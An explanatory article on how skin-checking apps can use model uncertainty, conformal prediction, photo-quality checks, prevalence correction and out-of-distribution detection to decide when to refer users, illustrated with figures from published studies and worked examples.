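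Measuring how much of a model's uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions could help an app decide whether to ask for a better photo or pass the case to a specialist, but the result depends heavily on the method. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared five methods on 5,920 skin images, most of them dermoscopic. For telling malignant lesions from the rest, disagreement made up 39% of the uncertainty with dropout, 16% with an ensemble and almost none with two other methods.

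The methods agreed much better on which lesions were difficult. The ensemble got 7.4% of cases wrong. When it abstained on the most uncertain fifth, it got 2.5% of the remaining cases wrong. By these figures, that fifth contained nearly three-quarters of the errors.

The remaining errors are more worrying because the networks made them confidently. Entropy generally rose with the number of methods that misclassified a lesion, but it dipped for the lesions that nearly all of them got wrong. Koole and colleagues also noticed that almost all the non-malignant lesions with very low entropy had a clinician's measuring marker in the image. The networks seem to have associated the marker with harmless lesions, although clinicians add one when they think a lesion is worth measuring.

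An ensemble can also rank cases better than a single network while giving less reliable probabilities. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, tested two small networks and their average on 917 images of cervical cells. The average halved the area under the error-coverage curve compared with the better network, but its calibration error rose from 2.5% to 3.4%, and it missed 14 abnormal cells instead of 10. With the right cut-off, the average could answer 73% of cases without a mistake, against 18% for the single network. But the researchers found that cut-off from the test results, so a clinic that chose one in advance couldn't count on zero errors.

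In *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification*, Islam and Ferdouse (2026) combined three networks and ran each 20 times with dropout. They used HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven categories, and held back a fifth of the images for testing. They counted a prediction as reliable if its entropy was below 1.0 and its top diagnosis had a probability of at least 0.7. These fixed cut-offs took no account of which condition ranked second.

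These rules kept 1,508 test images, about 75%, and the ensemble classified 96% of them correctly. The researchers don't report its accuracy without the filter, so it's unclear how much the filter helped. These images included 150 melanomas, and the ensemble classified ten of them as moles with high confidence.

The cut-offs allow this. If the ensemble gives a lesion a 70% chance of being a mole and a 30% chance of being melanoma, the entropy is only 0.61, so the lesion passes both tests and counts as a reliable "mole". Yet its chance of being melanoma is 15 times a 2% referral threshold.

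### Tests outside dermatology

Selective prediction can even make a model look worse. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from hospital records, chest X-rays or both. The main model that combined the two had an average calibration error of only 2%.

Across all patients, this model gave a patient with a condition a higher score than a patient without it 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers let the model abstain on uncertain cases, the figure fell to 71%, averaged over the possible cut-offs.

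A likely reason is that models rarely give a high probability to an uncommon condition. Many patients who have it get a middling probability, such as 40%, which has high entropy. Abstaining removes these patients, so a larger share of the remaining sick patients are ones the model confidently cleared. Temperature scaling didn't help, because in a yes-or-no prediction it changes the probabilities but not how cases rank by confidence. Giving uncommon conditions more weight in training raised the average to 76%, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

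The researchers blame poor calibration among the patients who have each condition, for whom the average error was 49%. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only people who turned out to have the condition, so the observed frequency is always 100%. By this measure, even the perfectly calibrated app from the earlier example, which gave everyone a 2% chance of cancer, would have an error of 98%. The 49% shows that the model gave many sick patients fairly low probabilities, but this may be because it couldn't tell them from healthy patients.

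Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialUQ*, tried a different signal on 25,596 chest X-rays. Their method runs a network on the whole image and on five crops of it, then measures how far the average prediction for the crops differs from the prediction for the whole image. Referring the 1,091 images (4.3%) with the largest differences caught 640 of 6,399 errors.

About 59% of the referred images were errors, compared with 25% of all images, so the signal was useful. But 5,759 of the other 24,505 images (23.5%) were also errors, only slightly below the overall rate. The researchers scored each image by the average squared gap between the network's probabilities and the truth, and counted the worst quarter as errors. An error therefore wasn't necessarily a misdiagnosis, and a quarter of the images would count as errors however good the network was.

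Ordinary entropy did far worse than chance on these X-rays. In random pairs of one error and one other image, the error had the higher entropy only 18% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a training method that made the network overconfident. On everyday photographs, with other networks, plain confidence ranked such pairs correctly 91% to 92% of the time and easily beat the cropping method. A developer therefore has to test a confidence score on the same model it will be used with.

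The cropping method also failed with one network on lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers. It ranked those pairs correctly only 37% of the time with that network, but 88% with another. A mole can also be a small spot in a large picture, so skin apps might have the same weakness, though this extrapolates from X-rays.

### Listing every condition that remains plausible

*Conformal prediction* gives a list of conditions instead of one diagnosis and makes the list long enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, describe the standard procedure:

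1. Collect *N* photos with known diagnoses that the network did not see in training.
2. Give each photo a score. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Choose α, the share of cases in which the list may leave out the true diagnosis.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (*N* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off, *q*.
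5. For a new photo, list every condition for which 1 minus its probability is no more than *q*.

With 99 photos and an α of 10%, *q* is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every condition with a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but a poor network produces long lists. It requires the calibration photos and the new photos to be *exchangeable*, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. The guarantee is an average over many people. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

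A guarantee that holds on average can fail for the condition that matters most. In the example above, a melanoma with a probability of 5% wouldn't be on the list. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) found this problem in HAM10000. Overall, the lists included the right diagnosis as often as promised, but more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma.

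The remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each condition, using only calibration photos of that condition. With an α of 5%, the list then includes melanoma for at least 95% of melanomas. If the app refers every user whose list includes a serious condition, its sensitivity for melanoma will also be at least 95%. This guarantee still holds if melanoma is rarer among app users than in the calibration photos, provided that the melanomas in both groups look alike.

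The guarantee doesn't limit how many healthy people the app refers. *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) tested a model on skin images taken without a dermoscope. Most benign lesions scored close to zero, but the scores of malignant ones were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1. If the spread were perfectly even, catching 95% of the cancers would require a cut-off of about 0.05, and the app would also refer every benign lesion that scored above it.

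Developers may have few photos of rare cancers. Ding and colleagues show that if a condition has fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration cases, the method has to include it in every list. The minimum is 19 cases for an α of 5% and 99 for an α of 1%. If a serious skin cancer has fewer cases than that, the app refers everyone.

Even with just enough cases, the result can be unreliable. With ten cases and a promised coverage of 90%, there is about an 11% chance that the true coverage for that condition is below 80%. Ding and colleagues pool conditions with similar scores to get enough cases. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates a cut-off for conditions with no calibration cases, but its guarantee applies only to the average over all conditions. It is therefore hardest to guarantee coverage for the rarest cancers, where a guarantee would be most valuable.

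In *Radiomics-Based Thyroid Nodule Classification with Label-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Testa, Brutti and Ferraro Petrillo (2026) tested a method that gives each nodule a list of possible labels. The method is designed to include the correct label at a set rate, guaranteed separately for benign and malignant nodules. On 1,000 ultrasound images, the lists included "malignant" for 92% of the cancers. For 37% of the images, the list contained both labels, and the researchers assigned those cases to a clinician. When the list contained only "benign", it was right just 73% of the time.

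Prevalence explains much of this, because about 71% of the nodules in the training set were malignant. In a group where only 2% were malignant, more than 99% of the method's benign-only answers would be right, assuming its rates of error and abstention stayed the same.

### Learning who should take the case

A confidence score depends only on the model, whereas learning to defer also takes account of the expert who would take the case. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues. The developer typically needs photos with both a confirmed diagnosis and the opinion of the kind of expert who will take over. In its simplest form, the cost of each case is:

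- the model's error, if the model answers
- the expert's error plus a fee for the expert's time, if the model defers

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses a cost of this kind. The model should defer when its own chance of error is higher than the expert's plus the fee. Suppose the fee is 0.05. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about a mole and a dermatologist has an 8% chance, the model should defer, because 0.13 is less than 0.20. If both have a 40% chance of being wrong, the model should not defer, because 0.45 is more than 0.40, even though it is less confident than in the first case. A biopsy might settle the second case, but the developer would have to include it as another option.

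Developers minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly and the number of errors changes in jumps. They can also give a missed melanoma a much larger penalty than an unneeded visit. Without the larger penalty, the system would learn to reduce the total number of errors but could still perform poorly on a rare cancer.

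The method works only if the referred case reaches an expert who resembles the one in the training data. SkinVision's specialist check comes close, because the company itself sends some photos to human reviewers. When an app merely tells users to find a doctor, the developer doesn't know which doctor they will see or whether they will go. *DeferredSeg* (2026) mentions versions of the method for settings where expert opinions are scarce, but these address a shortage of training data and don't make users more likely to see a doctor.

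### When the dangerous condition is rare

Referral should therefore still depend on the probability of serious disease, and low entropy should never cancel a referral. Confidence should serve only as an extra check on people below the referral threshold. High entropy or disagreement between networks could identify those whose low probability is least reliable, and the app could ask them for more information or refer them too.

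This would not help the four people whose melanomas the model confidently classified as harmless. If the model gave those melanomas almost no probability, the app would have to refer nearly everyone to catch them. Adding a second network may not help much either. The five methods Koole and colleagues compared used the same basic network and training images, and tended to make their worst mistakes on the same lesions.

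Finding those melanomas requires information that isn't in the photo, such as whether the mole has changed or bled. Developers can also check whether people the app reassured were later diagnosed with cancer, to learn which kinds of melanoma the model misses with high confidence.

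## What should the system do with a poor photo?

The system can ask for another photo when the first is poor, but people tire of retaking pictures, and some photos that look fine still cause a model to make mistakes.

### What goes wrong, and how often

A photo is usually poor because the camera focused on the wrong thing, a lamp threw glare across the skin, or the user stood too far away or cropped out the edge of a rash. A close-up may also lack anything that shows scale, so a doctor can't tell a 3 mm mole from a 10 mm one.

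In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Support Tool* (2023), Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues counted the faults in 1,700 photos that Stanford patients sent in for remote appointments. Trainee dermatologists judged 62% of the photos good enough for a clinical decision. The most common fault was poor lighting (12% of all photos), followed by blur (10%) and bad zoom or cropping (9%).

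Google's SCIN collection is probably closer to what a consumer app receives. Ward, Li and colleagues gathered it by showing ads to Americans searching for terms such as "hives on skin" (*Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, 2024). Over eight months, people contributed 5,033 cases with up to three photos each, often before they had seen a doctor. Dermatologists then marked whether each case was gradable, meaning that the photos were good enough to judge the condition.

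*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) reports that all three reviewers called the images gradable in 318 (44%) of the 716 released cases that had three reviewers. Some of the other 56% may still be usable. *Beyond Blur* (Engel, 2026) used 688 of the triple-reviewed cases, and its results imply that all three dermatologists could grade 312, none could grade 45, and they disagreed about the other 331. By majority vote, 79% were gradable. The share of photos counted as usable therefore depends heavily on who is judging and how many of them have to agree.

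Whether a dermatologist can suggest a diagnosis from a photo also depends on what else they know about the case. Most photos in *SCIN* (Rao, 2024) were sharp and well exposed, and sharpness was barely related to the dermatologists' confidence. They could suggest a diagnosis in 93% of cases that came with full answers about the person and the symptoms, and in 59% of cases with no answers. Rao concludes that this information mattered more than image quality.

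The gap exaggerates the effect, however, because three dermatologists reviewed each case in the first group and only one did in the second. The 93% probably includes every case that at least one of the three could diagnose. SCIN is also mostly rashes and infections, with less than 5% growths, and fine detail may matter more for moles.

Patients at specialist clinics take better photos. Ali, Thomsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis*, asked patients at two Danish hospital clinics to show a photo of their eczema. Doctors rated 60 of the 71 photos (85%) as good. But these patients had advantages that someone asking a consumer system about a new mole lacks. They already had a diagnosis, and they had taken a median of 15 photos in the past year to choose from. They usually chose one they had taken to show a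 doctor. The doctor rating the photo was also treating the patient and knew what the rash was.

Even with these photos, doctors often found it hard to judge features they would normally feel, such as swelling or thickening of the skin, and retaking the photo wouldn't help.

The results are less encouraging for spots that worry people. In *Direct-to-Patient Mobile Teledermoscopy*, Fan, Mattson and Twigg (2024) had 24 American veterans, most of them older men, photograph 56 lesions. A dermatologist found 59% of the ordinary phone photos clinically useful. Poor photos are a problem outside dermatology too. In *Evaluating a biochemical TB medication adherence test*, about 40% of the photos tuberculosis patients sent of their test results were hard to read.

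### How much does a better photo help?

Saade, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, compared diagnoses from three sets of photos of 360 patients at a Beirut hospital. Patients photographed their own skin without help, then again after brief training in lighting, focus and framing. A trainee dermatologist took the third set. Doctors who saw only the photos agreed with the in-person diagnosis 79% of the time for the patients' unaided photos, 84% for those they took after training and 87% for the trainee dermatologist's.

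A little instruction achieved more than half of the improvement. Among the 25 patients with cancer, agreement rose from 76% to 90% after training, but this group is too small to rely on. The study tested doctors, who can ignore a smudge or a ruler in the picture. *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer* points out that such things can mislead a model, so a model might gain more from a clean photo than a doctor would.

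### Automatic quality checks

An app can give this instruction when it is needed by checking photo quality automatically. The check uses another image classifier, which developers train on ratings of photo quality instead of diagnoses. It scores the photo and compares the score with a cut-off. If the photo fails, the app names the likely fault and asks for another photo.

Vodrahalli's team built an early example, TrueImage 2.0, from ten models. The software checks whether a photo is poor overall and, if so, whether the problem is blur, lighting or zoom. Given a random pair of one good and one poor photo, it ranked the good one higher 78% of the time. It recognised blur better than bad lighting.

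In 2021, Vodrahalli and colleagues tried it on 98 patients at two Stanford clinics. Their headline result was a 68% fall in the number of patients with a poor photo, but they report a fall of 56% across all 98 patients, from 34 people to about 15. The higher figure seems to leave out the 13 people who couldn't get a photo past the check in four attempts.

Patients took 1.7 photos on average and spent about 30 extra seconds on them. They had better light than most people have at home, and a coordinator to help them. No comparison group took a second photo without the software, so some of the improvement may have come from retaking the photo.

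Later work has mostly produced more training data and faster software. For *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography*, dermatologists labelled 36,509 photos from a skin-tracking app and gave reasons, such as bad framing, for rejecting poor ones. *DermAI* (2025) describes a phone app that prompts users to take a new picture in real time, but medical students, not patients, took the pictures in that project.

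Engel's system looks for the pattern of fine lines on the skin's surface, which vanishes when a photo is out of focus or badly lit. A neural network marks how clearly the lines show in each part of the photo, and a simple formula combines the results from up to three views. The formula gives a higher score for sharp lines in a close-up but not in a distant view, where they suggest that the user sent a second close-up by mistake. The neural network takes about 20 milliseconds per photo on an iPhone 12 mini, so the photo needn't leave the phone.

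The system rejected 38 of the 45 cases that none of the three dermatologists could grade, and only 18 of the 312 that all three could. When the dermatologists disagreed, it rejected just half of the cases that most of them considered ungradable. These were stored photos, so nobody knows how many contributors would have taken another photo, or whether the new one would have been better.

Engel set a lenient cut-off for photo quality, reasoning that rejecting a usable photo may keep a patient from care, while accepting a poor one mostly wastes a doctor's time. This makes sense if a doctor looks at every photo that passes. But if a model answers on its own, a poor photo that passes can lead to false reassurance, so a consumer app should probably be stricter, as long as people whose photos fail still get advice.

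### Choosing among several photos

An app could also ask for several photos and use the best one. Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, using nine image models and six public collections of skin images. They first calculated the largest possible gain from choosing between photos. If someone who knew the diagnosis picked a photo that the model classified correctly whenever there was one, the model's score would be about 20 points higher than with a random pick. The score was weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false labels.

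Gains were far smaller when the photo was chosen without using the correct answer. Picking the photo on which the model was most confident gained 3.7 points. The best selection method also used how typical each photo looked of the condition the model had named. It gained 4.4 points, less than a quarter of the possible gain. Averaging the model's probabilities across all the photos also gained 4.4 points, so an app that has several photos may as well use them all.

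No real method could achieve part of the 20-point gain, because that part comes from lucky guesses that only someone who already knew the answer could pick out. For example, a model that guesses at random between two conditions is right about half the time. If it guesses independently on two photos, at least one guess is right in three-quarters of cases, and someone who knew the answer could always choose the photo with the correct guess.

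However, the inconsistency behind the gain is real. On average, two photos of the same case received different diagnoses half the time. In two of the collections, a "case" was a patient with photos of different parts of the body, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the models also gave different diagnoses for repeated photos of a single lesion.

A quality check would miss many of these misleading photos. For example, it would find no fault in a sharp, well-lit picture of a mole taken from an unusual angle. *Out-of-distribution detection* methods, which flag inputs unlike the training data, would probably miss that picture too. They often examine the *embedding*, the list of numbers a network reduces an image to.

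Developers commonly train networks to produce similar embeddings for altered copies of the same picture, so that the network learns to ignore differences in how people take photos. Gröger and colleagues suspect that this training hides the evidence that a photo is unusual. An angled photo's embedding can look ordinary yet differ enough from a straight-on photo's to change the diagnosis, and the model can assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

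Phones can introduce a similar problem. In *Smartphone photos may be misleading doctors and putting patients at risk*, Payne and Wang (2026) warn that automatic enhancement may smooth the skin or even erase a rash. The enhanced photo could pass a quality check more easily than an unenhanced one.

Disagreement between photos can at least serve as a warning. SkinVision's rule is that users who get both a low and a high rating should follow the high one. This is cautious but produces more false alarms. If each photo of a harmless mole has an 80% chance of a low rating, and the errors are independent, only 64% of harmless moles will get low ratings on both photos. In practice, a mole that looks suspicious in one photo will often look suspicious in the next, so the true figure would lie between 64% and 80%.

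### When to ask for a retake

Asking for another photo makes sense when the expected benefit exceeds the trouble it causes and the risk that the user gives up:

(1 − *g*) × *B* > *t* + *g* × *L*

Here *g* is the chance that the user gives up, *B* is the harm a better photo is expected to prevent, *t* is the trouble of taking it, and *L* is the extra harm if the user gives up without getting the advice the app could have given straight away.

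Suppose the woman with the blurred photo of her calf has a 3% chance of cancer, going by her age, her answers and what little the photo shows. As before, an unneeded visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 50, so the referral threshold is about 2%. Without a new photo, the app should refer her, with an expected harm of 0.97. With a sharp photo, an app with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have an expected harm of 0.34, because it could safely reassure most people like her. The benefit, *B*, is the difference, 0.63.

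Half a minute of her time adds little by comparison, say 0.01. But if she gives up and stays at home, her expected cost is 1.5 instead of 0.97, so *L* is 0.53. The app should then ask for a retake only if the chance that she gives up is below about 53%.

The app can remove most of this risk by giving its advice before asking for another photo. It might tell her to see a doctor within two weeks, but add that a clearer photo could show she doesn't need to. If she gives up then, she already has the right advice, and *L* is close to zero as long as she follows it.

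Now suppose she mentions that the mole has doubled in size in two months and bled twice. Assume this raises her chance of cancer to 30%. The table shows what a sharp photo could do for her and two other people, assuming the app is equally accurate for all three.

| Chance of cancer before the retake | If the app flags the new photo | If it doesn't | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.04% | No visit either way |
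| 3% | 12% | 0.4% | Depends on the photo |
| 30% | 66% | 5% | Visit either way |

With these figures, a retake can change the decision to refer only if the starting chance is between about 0.4% and 14%. The woman with the bleeding mole needs a doctor whatever the photo shows, so the app should immediately tell her to see one. One harmless-looking photo is a poor reason to let her wait longer, even though it would lower her chance of cancer to 5%, below the 9% threshold for an urgent appointment in the earlier example. Models change their answers too often from one photo to the next.

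An app should ask about growth and bleeding before it tells the user the photo is blurry. People seem willing to answer. The questions in SCIN were optional, but about 80% of contributions included details such as symptoms or how long the problem had lasted. However, these contributors had volunteered for research.

The app should also stop asking after one or two failed retakes. The 13 Stanford patients who failed four times had a coordinator nearby, and someone alone at home would probably give up sooner. After the last failed retake, the app should say that it can't rate the spot and base its referral on the person's answers. This will send some healthy people to the doctor. *Challenges in Teledermoscopy Diagnostic Outcome Studies* describes this as a likely result of poor photos in general practice, although some of the accuracy studies it reviews excluded such photos.

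### Whose photos get rejected?

A quality check may reject one group's photos more often because it misjudges usable ones, or because that group's photos are harder to use. Engel tested for the first problem on cases where all three dermatologists agreed. The check accepted 93.5% of usable cases from people with the palest skin, 95.0% from the middle group and 94.7% from people with the darkest skin.

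Those figures conceal a difference between skin tones. Only 31 of these cases came from people with the darkest skin, so 94.7% can only mean 18 out of 19. The dermatologists must therefore have found the other 12 (39%) ungradable, compared with about 10% in the other two groups combined. The rest of Engel's percentages imply that the check rejected 11 of the 31 cases (35%) and about 14% of the others. The numbers are small and exclude every case on which the dermatologists disagreed. Phone cameras may have captured dark skin badly, or the dermatologists may have been less sure how to read it. Either way, a check that copies their judgement would turn these users away more often.

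Other evidence on skin colour is limited or suggests the opposite. TrueImage 2.0 ranked photos slightly less accurately for people with darker skin, but the study included too few of these people to rule out chance, and its clinic trial included nobody with the darkest skin type. *Predictors of high-quality patient-submitted skin images among the elderly* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,992 photos from 138 older patients and found that Black patients took better photos than White patients.

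The same researchers found that people over 80 took poorer photos than those aged 65 to 79 and had particular trouble judging distance. Average quality was still high, at 12.8 out of 14, so most older people can take good enough photos. But a strict check would probably reject photos from people over 80 more often, and skin cancer becomes more common with age.

None of these studies compares rejection rates for different parts of the body, but rates are likely to be higher for the back and scalp, which few people can photograph well on themselves. SkinVision's software already excludes ears, lips and skin folds. An app could suggest using a self-timer or ask whether someone else can take the picture. If the person lives alone, a third request for a sharper photo of a mole between the shoulder blades is unlikely to help, and the app should rely on the person's answers instead.

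## What if the condition is rare or the patient is unlike the training data?

A model can be wrong about a sharp, well-lit photo if its training data contained few similar cases. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Its various causes distort the model's probabilities in different ways.

A condition may be missing from the training data, in which case the model assigns all the probability to other conditions. Rare conditions can together make up a substantial share of cases. In the dataset used in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), the 26 most common skin conditions made up about 80% of cases, and hundreds of others made up the rest.

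A photo may also show an unusual form of a condition that is on the list. Most melanomas are dark, but amelanotic melanoma has no pigment and can look like a harmless pink bump. A model trained on dark melanomas is likely to give it a low melanoma probability. Estimates of the proportion of melanomas that are amelanotic range from 0.4% to 27.5%, according to *Amelanotic nodular melanoma misdiagnosed as a benign skin lesion*. Doctors also find it hard to diagnose, partly because it can be symmetrical, as *More than one shade of pink* notes. *Identifying the clinical and histopathological characteristics of amelanotic melanoma* (Sohail and Kavaklieva, 2024) reports a misdiagnosis rate of 87.5% in a series of 16 patients.

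If patients differ from those in the training data, for example in skin tone, a disease the model was trained to recognize may look different on them. The model's probabilities could then be too high or too low, and finding out which requires testing the model on similar patients.

Finally, the diseases may look the same as in the training data but be more or less common. This is the easiest problem to correct, because it changes the probabilities by a predictable amount.

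### Correcting a score for prevalence

Suppose developers calibrate a model at a skin-cancer clinic where 20% of spots are malignant. They then release it to the public, among whom only 1% of spots are malignant. Bayes' rule gives the corrected figure, using odds (the probability divided by 1 minus the probability):

new odds = old odds × (odds of cancer among the public ÷ odds of cancer at the clinic)

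The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, at the clinic and 1/99, or about 0.01, among the public. The correction therefore divides the odds implied by a score by about 25, which lowers a score of 30% to 1.7%.

| Score calibrated at the clinic | Chance of cancer among the public |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 14% |

An app that applied a 2% referral threshold to the uncorrected scores would refer people whose real chance of cancer was less than one in a thousand. To refer at a real chance of 2%, it would need a threshold of about 34% on those scores. For a model that covers many conditions, developers can multiply each probability by the ratio of the condition's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

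This correction uses an average for all users, which understates the risk for an older person with a changing mole. It also assumes that cancers and harmless spots each look the same in both places. Harmless spots seen at a clinic may be harder to tell from cancer, because someone was worried enough to have them checked.

*Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* reports that a commercial classifier flagged 63% of 114 melanomas and cleared 54% of 259 other lesions at two Australian general practices that focus on skin cancer. A flag multiplied the odds of melanoma by only 1.4, compared with 4.5 for the invented app in the earlier examples. Adjusting for prevalence can't fix this, because the scores barely distinguish melanomas from other lesions.

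Melanoma models often overestimate risk and have calibration problems on new data, according to *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025). The study tested the three best entries from a 2020 melanoma competition, without retraining, on 603 images from a New York cancer centre. In a consumer app, overestimating risk would lead to more unnecessary referrals.

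### Is the photo or the mix of conditions to blame?

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, argue that when a model does badly on patients' own photos, the mix of conditions matters more than poor image quality. They tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from Stanford's online consultation service. The model's top three suggestions included the right diagnosis in 82.6% of cases from sources similar to its training data, but at Stanford in only 73.6% of cases with photos taken by clinicians and 70.7% with photos taken by patients.

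The Stanford cases included more infections, such as ringworm and shingles, and less acne, eczema and psoriasis than the development data. When the researchers selected Stanford cases to match the development data's mix of conditions, accuracy rose by 10.0 points for clinicians' photos, closing the whole gap, and by 8.4 points for patients' photos, closing about 70% of it. Recalibrating the scores to Stanford's mix, without retraining the model, raised accuracy by 4 and 8 points, respectively. Adding Stanford cases to the training data, especially cases of conditions it had lacked, raised accuracy by about 13 points.

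Other results in the same study suggest that the mix of conditions plays a smaller role. When the researchers conversely selected development cases to match Stanford's mix, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, about a third of the gap. And when all three reviewing dermatologists agreed on the diagnosis, the model was right for 82% of clinicians' photos but 72% of patients' photos. The mix clearly matters, but something about patients' photos probably does too.

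A developer therefore needs to know what people will use the app for. The best evidence comes from *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the use of ModelDerm, an open-access skin checker that had received 1.69 million requests from 228 countries. ModelDerm's top suggestion was a cancer in 2.6% of requests from North America and 0.9% from Africa, and an infection in 17.1% of requests from Africa and 8.6% from Oceania. These are predictions, not confirmed diagnoses, so some of the variation may be error. If they are roughly right, no single correction for prevalence would suit every country.

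Han and colleagues didn't know which users had cancer, so they estimated sensitivity from hospital patients and specificity from users. In Korean hospital data, the model's top three suggestions included a cancer for 78.2% of malignant tumours and about 74% of melanomas. For users, the researchers assumed that every cancer suggestion was a false alarm. The resulting estimate of specificity was 88.0% in Korea, compared with 93.0% in the hospital data.

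The assumption makes little difference to the specificity, which would really be about 88.7% if 1% of the Korean requests showed cancer. The sensitivity is less certain, because it comes from cancers that doctors had already found, and the researchers regard it as a maximum. Even if it were that high for the public, more than one in five people with skin cancer would see three suggestions that didn't include any cancer.

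### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

An app could use out-of-distribution detection to abstain on unfamiliar conditions. Most methods work on the photo's embedding.

Distance methods measure how far a new photo's embedding lies from those of known conditions. For the widely used *Mahalanobis distance*, developers calculate the average embedding of each condition, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how embeddings spread around these averages. For a photo with embedding *z*, the squared distance to a condition is

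(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

The score is the smallest of these distances. Dividing by the spread makes an unusual value count for more in a direction where embeddings vary little. A simpler method measures the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest training photo.

Density methods estimate how many training photos are similar to a new photo and flag it if there are few. Developers can also train the network to label photos of rare conditions "unknown", in the hope that it will do the same for rare conditions that were not in its training data.

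Guha Roy and colleagues compared several of these methods on 14,427 cases. They treated the 26 most common conditions as known and divided 199 rare ones between training, tuning and testing, so that no rare condition in the test had appeared in training. They then took random pairs of cases, one with an unseen condition and one with a known condition, and measured how often each method scored the unseen one as more unfamiliar. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

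| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68% |
| Low confidence in the top diagnosis | 72% |
| One "unknown" class | 76% |
| A separate class for each rare training condition | 79% |
| Five such models combined | 83% |

The researchers think Mahalanobis distance did badly because some conditions had too few photos to estimate the spread of a 512-number embedding. Accuracy with the separate classes rose from 73% using 17 rare conditions to 79% using all 68, with no sign of levelling off, so collecting more rare cases would probably help. The combined models did best on dangerous conditions, ranking 89% of those pairs correctly, but there were only 64 high-risk cases.

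Later methods haven't solved the problem. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treated 40 skin conditions as known and 158 as unseen. Its method ranked about 73% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the best earlier method they tested. They had no real rare conditions to train on and used the edges of known lesions as substitutes, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 83%.

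Standard scores for detecting unfamiliar images can miss a change of camera as well as a new disease. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) tested whether these scores could pick out smartphone photos when the known images came from dermoscopes. The distance scores correctly ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs of smartphone and dermoscopic images, which is worse than guessing, because the smartphone photos lay closer to the known conditions than the dermoscopic test images did. A separate classifier trained on the same embeddings to tell the two sources apart scored 72% to 81%, so the embeddings did contain information about the image source.

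Tran's models are a special case because their developers trained them to ignore differences between these two sources. But developers use this kind of training to help models cope with new cameras, and it may also disable the warning that a camera is new.

### Rare diseases that look like common ones

None of these methods can reliably flag a rare disease that looks like a common one. If an amelanotic melanoma looks just like a harmless pink bump, its embedding lies among those of harmless bumps, where the distance to the training data is short and the density is high. An "unknown" class doesn't help either, because the network can't learn to give that label to the melanoma without also giving it to the harmless bumps.

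Better calibration won't help the app detect a melanoma that looks like a harmless bump. Suppose one in 200 bumps with this appearance is a melanoma. A perfectly calibrated model would give each a 0.5% chance of being melanoma, so an app that refers people at 2% or above would reassure everyone, including the person with melanoma. More information could change that. If rapid growth is ten times as common among the melanomas as among the harmless bumps, learning that a bump has grown rapidly raises the chance to 4.8%, which is enough for a referral.

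Vision-language models aren't limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, so they can at least name a rare disease. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on a collection of 6,354 cases from dermatology journals, covering 2,101 conditions. The models received the photos, the patient's history and any test results, but no description of the skin. The best model gave the right final diagnosis 26% of the time. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, and all 22 models were open-weight, so leading chatbots may do better on the cases people bring them. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right referral.

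### Skin tone

Public collections of skin images contain far more light skin than dark. Dermatologists usually record skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model's sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were both significantly lower for types III to VI than for lighter skin. Newer chatbots have replaced that model, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is now.

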